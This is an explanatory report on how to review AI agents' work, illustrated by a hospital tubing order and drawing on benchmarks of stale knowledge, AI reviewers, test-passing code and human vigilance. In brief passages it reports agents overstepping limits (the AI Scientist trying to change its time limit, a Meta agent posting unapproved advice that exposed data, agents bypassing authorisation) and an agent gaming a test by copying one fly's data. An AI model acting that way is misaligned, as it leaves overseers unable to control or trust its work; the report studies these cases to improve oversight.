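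The columns use different scales. The SpecGAP score is an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of reported gaps that were real and R is the share of deleted requirements the reviewer found. Partial matches get half credit. On SilentSwap, a case scores 1 if the reviewer correctly explains all five changes, 0.5 for four and 0 for fewer. On FeedbackTrace, a case scores 1 if the reviewer names the same decision, effect and point to confirm as the reference answer, and 0.5 for a partial match.

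Even the best reviewers scored only about 0.5 on the real pushback cases. The scores depend somewhat on the grader, and GLM-5.3's 0.518 is the average of 0.570 from one grading model and 0.465 from the other. The reviewers were also told that every case contained a decision to find, an advantage they would lack in practice.

In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave three of the reviewers 50 FeedbackTrace cases that warranted telling the user something and 50 that didn't. With organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the cases that warranted it, but also 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 wrongly flagged only 16%, but it also flagged only 54% of the cases that warranted it.

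Organising the evidence helped reviewers locate a problem more than it helped them understand it. Averaged over the eight models, the SilentSwap score for locating the changed lines rose from 0.41 to 0.56, while the score for explaining the changes rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. On FeedbackTrace, the average score for naming the decision rose from 0.42 to 0.47.

Organising the evidence helped more clearly on long traces. Working from the original material, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of cases in the shortest third of traces, but in 42% in the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. But reviewers often failed even when they had the evidence. Sun and colleagues examined these three models' FeedbackTrace failures with organised evidence, and in every one the reviewer had been shown the relevant events.

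These scores probably aren't the best that AI reviewers can do, because six of the eight models ran with reasoning switched off and the other two ran with it on a low setting. The benchmark also covers only software, where a reviewer can inspect the code. A reviewer of the tubing order would have a much shorter trace to read, but might not have the information to tell what the nurse meant. For now, an AI reviewer is more useful for suggesting what to ask the nurse than for confirming that the agent understood her.

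### Would a clearer instruction be enough?

Someone might object that this review makes up for badly written requests, and that the hospital should teach nurses to write better ones. The Ambig-SWE results partly support this. Every model did better with a complete description than with a short one and the chance to ask questions, and the difference was significant each time. A form with fields for the item, quantity and delivery date would probably prevent more misread tubing orders than a reviewer would catch, and cost less.

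Deciding what to include in a prompt is difficult. Passi and Singh watched the computational biology team argue about this while writing tasks for its agents. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but it used more tokens with the maximal one, which therefore cost more. The project's supervisor worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the task. The supervisor was mainly concerned with fair testing, but a nurse who specifies every detail has also done most of the agent's work.

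A complete instruction also can't prevent mistakes that arise after planning. The AI Scientist had an explicit time limit and tried to change it. The SilentSwap documents stated the required behaviour in full, and the altered code still passed the existing tests. Sun and colleagues introduced those changes deliberately, so the benchmark shows that tests can miss departures from clear instructions, but not how often agents make them. Some questions arise only after the nurse writes her request. She can't say whether Tuesday would be acceptable if nobody yet knows that the usual supplier has run out.

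Clear instructions also make review easier. If the nurse writes only "replace the pumps' tubing", a reviewer who sees an order for a month's supply has to ask her whether the quantity is right. If she writes "one set for each of our eight pumps, by Friday", anyone who compares the order with her message can see the mistake.

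## How does review catch an agent that relies on outdated sources?

The reviewer has to find out what information the agent relied on and whether it is still correct. Comparing an order with the nurse's request won't show that the information was outdated. If she asked for one set of tubing for each of eight pumps by Friday, an order for eight sets of a withdrawn product matches her message exactly.

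### Three routes to outdated information

An agent may draw on what its language model learned in training, which ends at a cutoff date. When asked which tubing fits a pump, the model may name a product that the manufacturer stopped selling two years ago. An agent may also retrieve a document that has been replaced, such as the March edition of a product list after the July edition has come out. Or it may reuse information it read or stored earlier that has since changed. The purchasing agent might note that a supplier has the tubing in stock, then order from that supplier a month later without checking again.

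In each of these cases, the output looks sound, so a reviewer who checks only for invented facts and faulty logic will approve the order.

In one incident at Amazon, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon confirmed this in a March 2026 statement that disputed much of a Financial Times report linking outages on its shopping site to AI-assisted changes. The company also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026), which covered the statement on 12 March, quotes it with "an agent" instead of "an AI tool". Amazon did not say which outage this was or what the advice had been.

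Amazon called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. That may explain why the outage was so large, but not why the engineer made the mistake. The tool had inferred the advice, so the wiki may not have stated it explicitly, and a reviewer who searched for a matching sentence might not have found the problem. The age of the page would have been a better warning.

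### Knowledge fixed at training

Outdated knowledge is easiest to measure in software, because developers keep old versions of libraries (packages of ready-made code) and record what changed. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three Python libraries. The models had to fill in missing function calls, name functions from their descriptions and recall the exact inputs that functions take. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones. Naming the version in the prompt didn't help, but including the relevant documentation raised accuracy on function calls by 10 to 20 points.

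The models in this test had no tools, whereas an agent could have looked the functions up. But Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent does that only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. A model that doesn't know a function has changed will write a familiar call. If that call still runs, no error message will prompt the agent to check.

A recent training cutoff doesn't guarantee recent knowledge. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions and examined which library versions they chose. The choices clustered around releases 9 to 31 months older than each model's cutoff. When the models had to state a version for each library, they included one with a publicly known security flaw in 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the flaw was already public before the model's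 cutoff. The study covered only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, so the rate in ordinary programming is probably lower. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version limits from an outside source substantially reduced the problem.

A model may fail to follow the right document even when it is in the prompt. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to Python libraries that were too recent for 11 models to have learned in training. With only a short description of the change, about 75% of the models' programs used the updated function, and 43% of those ran. With full documentation, 66% ran. Prompting the models to reason first or check their own code added about 11 percentage points. These were older models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, and current ones would probably do better. Still,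 an agent whose trace shows that it opened the current product list may not have ordered from that list.

### Superseded documents

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how models answer when a search returns old and new versions of the same fact. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and wrote 96,124 questions with both a current and an outdated answer. They then tested models on 10,000 of them, using a search engine that held old and new versions of the articles. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing 0, and a wrong answer −1.

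The best of the three main models, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 51.7%. Performance fell by at least 20% when an outdated passage appeared beside the current one, even though the prompt included the date of every document and an instruction to prefer the newest information. An outdated passage on its own was worse than no passage. The models often gave confident wrong answers when they had only outdated text, but tended to respond that they didn't know when they had no relevant text.

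Newer models seem to cope better with documents that are plainly old. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models fixed sets of documents for 144 questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% correctly when it saw only the documents it needed, and 64.6% when the researchers added outdated ones. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when they also added pages that were on topic but answered a different question, such as a page about a US record when the question was about the world record. Many of these pages were newer than the correct one, so choosing the latest document no longer worked.

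The models also relied heavily on the dates attached to documents. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. An internal wiki can create the same problem by accident, because correcting a spelling mistake on a page of old instructions may give the page a new "last updated" date.

### Stale memory

Many agents keep notes from one run to the next. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios in which something a user said later made an earlier statement untrue without directly contradicting it. In some, both statements concerned the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle later mentioned setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In others, a change in one fact made another untrue. For example, someone who cycled to work might break a leg. The researchers placed both statements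 in long conversation histories and then made three kinds of request.

The table shows how often two systems responded correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best of the ordinary models, had the conversation history in its context. CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built, keeps a separate memory and reviews old entries whenever new information arrives.

| Kind of request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on effect | CUPMem, same fact | CUPMem, knock-on effect |
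|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Depends on the current fact without mentioning it | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |

Gemini often recognised that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but still went along with requests that assumed it was true. Hospital staff often make such requests, such as "Reorder the usual tubing", which assumes that the tubing is still sold and still fits. These results suggest that an AI reviewer should check whether each stored fact is still true, because a general instruction to look for problems may not prompt this check.

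*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of leaving an old entry in memory. The researchers gave two small open models four numbered statements and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When they replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the obsolete answer.

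The test may exaggerate the effect, because many of the obsolete facts were true and the "current" ones were invented. One statement, for instance, replaced Pierre Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. Training therefore biased the models towards the old answer, a bias that is less likely with a note about a supplier's stock. But agents with tools show a similar weakness. On the hardest tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents acted on the latest value in only 30 of the 55 episodes in which they had retrieved it from memory.

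### Checking the sources behind an order

For every claim that would change the order if it were false, the agent should record the source, its version and the date it read it. Suppose the agent prepares the tubing order on 9 July. Its record might look like this:

| What the order relies on | Source | Version | Date read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 6 has eight pumps of one model | Hospital equipment register | Updated 2 July | 9 July |
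| The tubing fits that model | Manufacturer's compatibility sheet | January edition | 9 July |
| The manufacturer still sells the tubing | Hospital product list | March edition | 9 July |
| The supplier has eight sets in stock | Agent's own notes | Written 11 June | 9 July |

If the record gave only the date the agent read each source, all four claims would look equally current. The reviewer can see from the versions that the last two need attention. If the agent can't name a source for a claim, the claim may come from the model's training, and the agent should look it up.

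The reviewer then compares each version with the version of record, the copy that the responsible organisation treats as authoritative. For the tubing, that is the manufacturer's current catalogue. A January compatibility sheet is fine if the manufacturer hasn't issued a newer one. An ordinary program can compare edition numbers, so this step often doesn't need an AI reviewer. If an internal wiki has no version of record, the reviewer has to ask whoever is responsible for the page.

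Reviewers also need to keep their own reference material up to date. Hu and colleagues found that 86% of the mistakes they examined in the reference answers of their question sets came from facts or web pages that had changed since the answers were written.

The agent should recheck fast-changing facts just before it acts on them. Stock and prices can change while an order waits for a buyer's approval, so checking them during planning isn't enough. The agent should check them again after the approval, immediately before it sends the order. If something important has changed, it should return the order to the buyer.

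When two sources disagree on something that would change the order, the agent should send both to a person, with their dates. Suppose the hospital's list includes the tubing but the manufacturer's website doesn't. The manufacturer may have withdrawn the product, or the website may cover another country. An agent that simply trusts the newer page could choose wrongly, as the models did with newer pages that answered a different question. Buyers will get fewer of these queries if the hospital decides in advance which source takes priority, for instance the manufacturer's catalogue over its own list.

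Finally, the hospital should retire documents once it replaces them. It can move the March list out of the agent's search folder or mark it as superseded, and do the same with the agent's notes and saved order templates. CUPMem's results support this approach. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% overall without CUPMem and 68.0% with it. But the same team designed both the method and the test, and CUPMem still did poorly on requests that depended on the current fact without mentioning it.

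A retired document can be kept rather than deleted, because a buyer may want to know what the ward ordered last year. *PACMI* (2026) allows for this by instructing its AI reviewer to count the use of an old memory as an error only if the answer treats it as current.

### Setting a maximum age

Checking every source before every step would be slow, so the hospital needs to decide how old a copy can be before the agent must read the source again. Suppose a source changes at random, on average once every T days. Divide the t days since the agent read it into n short intervals, each with a chance t/(nT) of a change. The chance of no change is (1 − t/(nT))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−t/T) as the intervals become shorter. The copy is therefore out of date with probability

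p = 1 − exp(−t/T).

If a product list changes every 30 days on average, a 7-day-old copy is out of date with probability 1 − exp(−7/30), or about 21%. To keep the probability no higher than q, the copy must be no older than −T × ln(1 − q) days, where T is the average number of days between changes. For a 5% limit, that is 30 × 0.0513, or about 1.5 days. When q is small, the maximum age is roughly q × T.

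An order that relies on several facts needs more recent copies of them than an order that relies on one. If it depends on four facts that change independently, each every 30 days on average, one of them changes every 7.5 days on average. Keeping the chance that any of the four is out of date below 5% requires re-reading them about every nine hours. The right limit also depends on how serious a mistake would be. The hospital might accept a 5% risk of using an outdated price, but not of using outdated information about whether tubing fits a pump.

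The formula gives the wrong interval when changes follow a schedule. If the hospital publishes a new list on the first of each month, a copy read on 2 July is good until the end of the month, but the formula would have the agent re-read it after 1.5 days. A copy read on 31 July is out of date the next day, yet the formula would still let the agent use it. The agent should instead read the list whenever a new edition is due. Changes can also come in bursts, for example when a manufacturer discontinues a whole product range, so a withdrawal notice should prompt a check however recent the copy is.

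The average time between changes is often uncertain too. If four changes occur in 120 days, the estimated average is 30 days, but with so few changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 110 days. The maximum age for a 5% risk could be from about 14 hours to more than five days. Starting near the short end is safer, and the hospital can relax the limit as it collects more data.

The formula also assumes that the source was correct when the agent read it. A wiki page may already be outdated by then, and rereading it doesn't correct it, so its age should be counted from the last time someone confirmed its content.

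### Does live search solve the problem?

Source records and age limits may still be needed when an agent can search the web, because search doesn't prevent every error about changing facts. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models with and without search on their 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks. Search improved every model, but GPT-5.4, the best overall, still answered only 70.1% correctly, up from 48.6% without search.

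It still got about three in ten questions wrong, though many of the questions were deliberately hard. It scored 85.7% with search on the easiest of the three sets and 54.7% on the hardest, where each question had been revised until leading models consistently failed. It would probably make fewer errors on everyday questions.

The researchers examined the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to find out why search hadn't been enough. They checked whether each model had found the information it needed, then ran it again with only the correct pages. If the model succeeded but failed again when the other pages were restored, they attributed the error to distraction. Distraction was the main problem. The models had often found the right answer but chosen another because of conflicting pages, so better search results alone would not have fixed the errors.

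Old text with a new date makes the choice harder still. Hu and colleagues added republished old pages and invented facts from suspicious-looking websites to the other distracting material in their fixed document sets, and GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell to 43.1%. It rose to 57.6% when the model judged each document's relevance and reliability in a separate step before answering. The same step lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 34.8% to 19.8%, so a hospital should test this step with its own model before relying on it.

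Search also helps only if the agent uses it and understands what it finds. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that could search the internet but still failed to find the right function for an older library version. Some of what the purchasing agent needs isn't on the web. If Ward 6 replaced its pumps last week and nobody updated the equipment register, the agent can't find out by searching that the old tubing no longer fits.

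## How does review catch advice that is technically correct but operationally wrong?

People who know the setting where the advice will be used have to examine it, and someone has to try it there on a small scale before others depend on it. Advice that is technically correct but operationally wrong is the hardest of the three errors to find because the reviewer has no document that contradicts it. An order for pumps conflicts with the nurse's message, and an order for withdrawn tubing conflicts with the manufacturer's current catalogue, but an order for tubing that meets the specification and doesn't fit the pump agrees with both.

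The reviewer needs to know the setting. For a hospital order, that includes how much the storeroom holds, when the ward can take deliveries, which purchases need approval, what equipment the product must work with, and whether the nurses know how to use it. An AI reviewer that sees only the order and the specification will probably approve the tubing for the same reason the agent chose it.

### Knowing the drugs but not the clinic

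*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on real patient records from north-west England. The model had to find medication problems and propose what to do about them. An experienced clinician graded its answers for 277 patients. The model flagged every patient who had a problem and cleared 83% of those who didn't, but it got both the problems and the response fully right for only 46.9% of patients.

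The researchers sorted 178 failures by cause and found that failures to reason about context outnumbered factual errors by six to one. Sometimes the model applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient, and sometimes it misunderstood how clinics deliver care in practice. The same patterns appeared across a range of other models and configurations.

The researchers deliberately included many complicated cases, so the 46.9% is not an estimate for ordinary patients. It also rests on one clinician's judgment, and the model had no reference works to consult. Even so, the clinician saw the same records as the model and could tell which advice was unsuitable. A test that checked only whether the model had noticed a problem would have missed most of these failures.

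### Right answers from a wrong method

An agent's work can also pass a stated check by luck. Passi and Singh describe an agent working with tracking software's estimates of every fruit fly's forward speed in each frame of a video. The agent picked one fly with a heavily labelled track and in effect copied that fly's data to stand for all the others. The output file looked tidy, and the averages happened to fall within the test's tolerance. The laboratory's rule is to calculate a figure for each fly before averaging, because the comparison is scientifically meaningful only if it preserves the variation between flies.

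A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the flies' speeds follow a normal distribution and the test accepts any answer within half a standard deviation of the group's average. The speed of one fly picked at random would then pass 38% of the time. The same shortcut would pass on two separate groups of flies about 15% of the time, and on three groups about 6%. So repeating a test on new data exposes a lucky method fairly quickly, provided someone knows the right answers. Checking the intermediate results would be quicker still, because in a table with one row per fly, the copied rows would have been identical.

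Errors in the laboratory's task of classifying leg movements can be harder to see. The agent calculates each leg tip's speed from its position, smooths out the noise and applies a cutoff. Below 20 millimetres per second the leg is labelled as on the ground, and above that as swinging through the air. These labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also needs a second file that marks the walking periods frame by frame. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent passes data between the two programming languages without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

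The project's lead researcher checked whether the left and right legs alternated, where the speed curve crossed the cutoff, and whether the marked walking periods lined up with the movement. A trained classifier might label the legs just as well as a cutoff, but he could see the cutoff on the plot. These checks would quickly reveal if the agent had plotted the wrong body part. They could all pass despite a one-frame shift, so someone would also need to compare a few labels with the video.

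A good result can hide a broken rule as well as a poor method. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". Benchmarks that score only the outcome give the same mark to an agent that bypasses authorisation as to one that follows every required step. For example, the right tubing would still arrive if the purchasing agent exceeded its spending limit without asking a buyer. The paper's method therefore also checks whether the agent followed policy and whether its statements match the data it observed.

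### Code that passes its tests

The programs that Sun and colleagues deliberately altered for SilentSwap still passed their existing tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often agents' ordinary work passes its tests but is still unusable. The agents worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. For METR, four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for three projects. The tests had passed 265 of these changes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

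Because maintainers' decisions vary, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turned a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. The agents' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

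Only some of these rejections were for operational errors. In some cases, the tests were too weak to catch that a change contained bugs or didn't solve the problem, so the work wasn't technically correct. Other changes solved the problem but broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't follow its standards. These are closer to the tubing that doesn't fit, because the change doesn't suit the rest of the project.

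Better test scores didn't always mean more usable work. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional changes failed on code quality, so the maintainers' acceptance rate barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent model in the study, improved mainly on quality, so newer models may well have narrowed the gap further.

METR doesn't claim that the gap reflects a fixed limit on what agents can do, and it thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use.

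Tests can be too strict as well as too weak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write a test to confirm one specific change, so it may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this in a sample of 27 problems and found one case.

### The Meta incident

An agent can contribute to harm just by giving advice. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to internal messages and an incident report seen by The Information. An employee followed the advice. For almost two hours, staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest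 severity rating and said that "no user data was mishandled".

The Verge describes the agent's advice as inaccurate but doesn't say what it was, so we can't confirm that the advice was technically correct and wrong only for Meta's systems. The advice may not fully explain the harm either. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) cites The Information as reporting that other security issues made the incident more severe.

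The incident is still a useful example because nobody adequately tested the advice before acting on it. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the employee knew from a footer that the reply came from a bot, and that "other checks" would have prevented the incident. A footer can make a reader cautious, but it doesn't show whether a change is safe on a particular system. Since the change might affect permissions, someone could have tried it on a test system first and then listed who could open the data. Asking the engineer to approve the reply would have added a review, but the engineer might have checked only whether it sounded right and approved it.

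### Reviewing tubing that meets the specification

Suppose the purchasing agent recommends the cheaper tubing that meets the specification but doesn't fit Ward 6's pumps. The specification covers the connector to the patient's line, but not the section inside the pump. On this product, that section is too thick for the pump's door to close.

The reviewer should be someone who runs the operation, such as the technician who maintains the pumps or a senior nurse on the ward. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, make a similar point about banks. When an automated system flags a possible compliance violation, judging whether the agent's decision was defensible takes domain expertise as well as skill at sorting alerts. At the hospital, the buyer would learn more by asking the technician what will happen between the delivery of the box and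 the moment fluid reaches a patient than by asking whether the tubing meets the specification, which it does. To answer, the technician would have to picture loading the tubing into the pump.

The technician won't be available for every order, so the hospital also needs a written list of local constraints. For Ward 6, it might look like this:

| Kind of constraint | What the ward needs | How to check an order |
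|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Tubing that works with its pump model | Find the product number on the pump manufacturer's list |
| Capacity | No more than 200 sets in the storeroom | Add the order to the current stock |
| Timing | Deliveries on weekdays before 3 p.m. | Read the supplier's delivery slot |
| Local rules | Infection control's approval for new disposable products | Look for the approval record |
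| People | Training before nurses use a different type of tubing | Ask the senior nurse who has had it |

The agent can read this list before it recommends a product, and a program can do most of the checks. Each entry needs an owner and a date, because the ward may replace its pumps or move to a larger storeroom. The list should stay short, partly because long lists tire reviewers.

The hospital should try the new tubing before the ward depends on it, for example by buying one box and keeping patients on the old tubing. The technician would load a set into a spare pump, find that the door won't close, and stop the order at the cost of one box. If the door did close, the technician should run water through the pump and measure the flow, because tubing that fits can still deliver fluid at the wrong rate. If the pump is set to 100 millilitres an hour and delivers 88, the tubing has failed the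 trial even though nothing looks wrong.

The number of sets the hospital needs to test depends on how common the fault is. If the tubing never fits, one set is enough to show it. But suppose one set in 20 triggers a false blockage alarm. A trial of n sets finds at least one such fault with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 sets. The hospital would need 59 sets for a 95% chance. A small trial without faults is therefore good evidence that the tubing usually works, but it could easily have missed a rarer problem.

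The hospital can test advice that doesn't involve a product by collecting the agent's recommendations for a while without acting on them, and comparing them with what staff decide. Normand and colleagues similarly had a clinician grade a model's recommendations on past records. This can reveal unsuitable advice without putting patients at risk, but it can't show what would have happened if someone had followed it.

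Catching this kind of advice requires a later check of the outcome. Before the order goes out, the buyer should decide what to measure and when. For example, two weeks after delivery, the buyer could ask the ward how many sets it had used, returned or thrown away, and how often the pumps had raised alarms. The stock system alone may not be enough, because it would show boxes leaving the storeroom whether nurses used the tubing or threw it away.

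Normand and colleagues looked for a way to judge medication reviews from records alone. Doctors changed patients' medication within three months after 30.8% of reviews that had recorded a problem and after 30.2% of reviews that had found none. A recorded change was therefore almost useless for judging whether the review had found a real problem, so the researchers needed a clinician to examine each patient.

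Reducing clinicians' errors may not visibly improve patients' health either. Normand and colleagues summarise a trial covering 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI system checking their work. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but the differences in how patients said they were doing soon afterwards were modest and not statistically significant. The effect may have been too small to detect, or the patients may have needed longer to benefit. The hospital should count both mistaken orders and problems on the ward, since one can change without the other.

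Outcome checks also miss advice that staff reject. If buyers turn down every unfamiliar product, the products they order may work well, but the hospital won't learn whether any of the rejected ones were better. To find out, the hospital could occasionally put a rejected product through the spare-pump trial.

Whenever a person overrides the agent, they should record the reason. A reason such as "unsuitable" is too vague to help with the next order. Sun and colleagues use three-sentence entries for an agent's choices, and the same format suits overrides: "The agent chose tubing from the written specification alone. The pump door won't close on it. Confirm that the pump manufacturer lists the product for this model." The last sentence can become a new check with little rewriting.

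Before adding the check, the hospital should run it on past orders to confirm that it catches the mistaken order without flagging many that worked. Someone who knows the ward should also confirm the buyer's reason for rejecting the product, because the buyer may have rejected a good product out of habit, and a permanent check would repeat that mistake. The record should also include near misses. Passi and Singh recommend that incident reports cover departures from a proper method, so the fruit fly shortcut would count even though its answer passed.

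### How much would a better specification prevent?

In this example, the mistake in the tubing order came from a poor specification, and one more line naming the pump model would have prevented it. The hospital should add such lines whenever it can, because they are quick to write and an ordinary program can often check them.

METR's results suggest that a specification can't capture everything, though. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. The artificial setting or later changes in standards may explain some of these rejections. But if the people who apply a standard don't always reach the same decision, a written version of it will leave some cases open. The clinician in the medication study also worked from the same records as the model, so adding facts to those records might not have been enough. The model also had to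 apply the facts in a way that would work in a real clinic.

The prompt for the fruit fly task could have included an instruction to calculate an average for each fly first. But other scientists will phrase the same request differently, as Passi and Singh point out, so one careful prompt doesn't protect everyone who uses the agent.

The constraints the hospital can write down in advance are mostly stable facts that somebody already knows, such as pump models, storage limits, delivery hours, spending limits and required approvals. Staff can add others if asked about the last few orders that went wrong, but they are less likely to mention habits they no longer notice. For example, nurses may always open tubing with gloves on, and nobody would think to specify packaging that allows this until a new product arrives in a wrapper that slips.

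Other constraints arise only when something changes. A supplier may start delivering larger boxes that don't fit the ward's shelves, or two products that work well separately may not work together. No list written beforehand would include these, so the hospital should keep its first order of any new product small, even when every check has passed.

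## Who should do the reviewing, and how much do they catch?

The hospital should use three kinds of reviewer: ordinary software to check anything the hospital can write as a fixed rule, an AI reviewer to screen the rest, and people to judge what the AI reviewer flags. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs, because otherwise the hospital might learn of mistakes in them only from the wards. How much this catches depends on the share of real errors each reviewer finds (its detection rate), how often it flags sound work (its false alarms), and how rare errors are.

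### What each reviewer can check

A software check applies a fixed rule, such as requiring an order to be below the agent's spending limit or the product number to be on the pump manufacturer's list. It costs almost nothing and applies the rule the same way to every order. An AI reviewer can compare a nurse's message with an order without a separate rule for every item a nurse might want. A person can also look for information outside the record, for example by phoning the ward to ask what the nurse meant.

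| Reviewer | Good at checking | Tends to miss | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software check | Quantities, dates, spending limits, approved products | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Rules that have gone out of date |
| AI reviewer | Whether a request, a plan and an order agree | Facts missing from the material it receives | Long traces, weaknesses it shares with the agent |
| Person | Local conditions and unstated needs | Rare errors, details buried in long traces | Haste, tiredness, trust in a system that is usually right |

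*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends using the simplest mechanism that can detect each kind of error. For instance, a program should compare the edition of the product list with the manufacturer's catalogue, leaving the ward's senior nurse free to judge whether a new type of tubing will work at the bedside.

Even a simple check can mislead. Jarmak separates whether a check ran properly, on the right version of the work, from whether it can tell good work from bad. If the agent changes the supplier after the order has passed, the hospital has checked an outdated version of the order. A check can also measure the wrong thing. In one set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work every time but solved the task only 44% of the time. A check for whether it had submitted something would have passed every time.

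### Why people miss rare errors

Someone who reviews a good agent sees mostly sound work, and people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images somewhat like airport X-rays. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

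Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff replied in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses were slips made in haste. In their experiment, ten people who couldn't change an answer missed 10% of targets when half the images contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Ten others could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 27% of the rare targets at first, but only 10% after corrections. They had evidently noticed many of the targets just after answering that there were none.

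Later evidence suggests that haste is only part of the problem. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated people's ability to distinguish targets from other objects and the amount of evidence they want before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be an overestimate. Professional screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

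The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A buyer who is told after each approval that the order was fine may likewise become less ready to question the next one.

The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was placing short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among long stretches of rare ones without feedback. It also increased false alarms.

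A type of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted items in 92% of cases when the items appeared more than 1% of the time, but in only 27% of cases when they appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A buyer who regularly finds orders based on old product lists could still miss the one order a year for tubing that doesn't fit.

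Reading a trace takes longer than glancing at a picture and requires more reasoning, so the hospital shouldn't expect the same percentages. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their explanation applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas their participants answered in under three seconds on average. But a buyer who approves each order at a glance works much like those participants. The hospital could hold approved orders for ten minutes so the buyer can take back a hasty approval.

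People watching for brief, rare signals also generally detect fewer of them as a session goes on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening medical images is different because each image stays in view until the expert moves on. Reading a paused run or a finished trace is closer to screening than watching an agent live, where each step soon gives way to the next. This is a good reason to stop the agent at a checkpoint instead of asking a buyer to follow it all afternoon.

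### Trust in an agent that is usually right

People also tend to accept a system's output too readily when it has usually been right, which researchers call automation bias. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found signs of it in interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent live, and most never deliberately read its reasoning as it worked. They noticed problems indirectly, such as when a run took unusually long. When they did step in, some couldn't get the agent back on track and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

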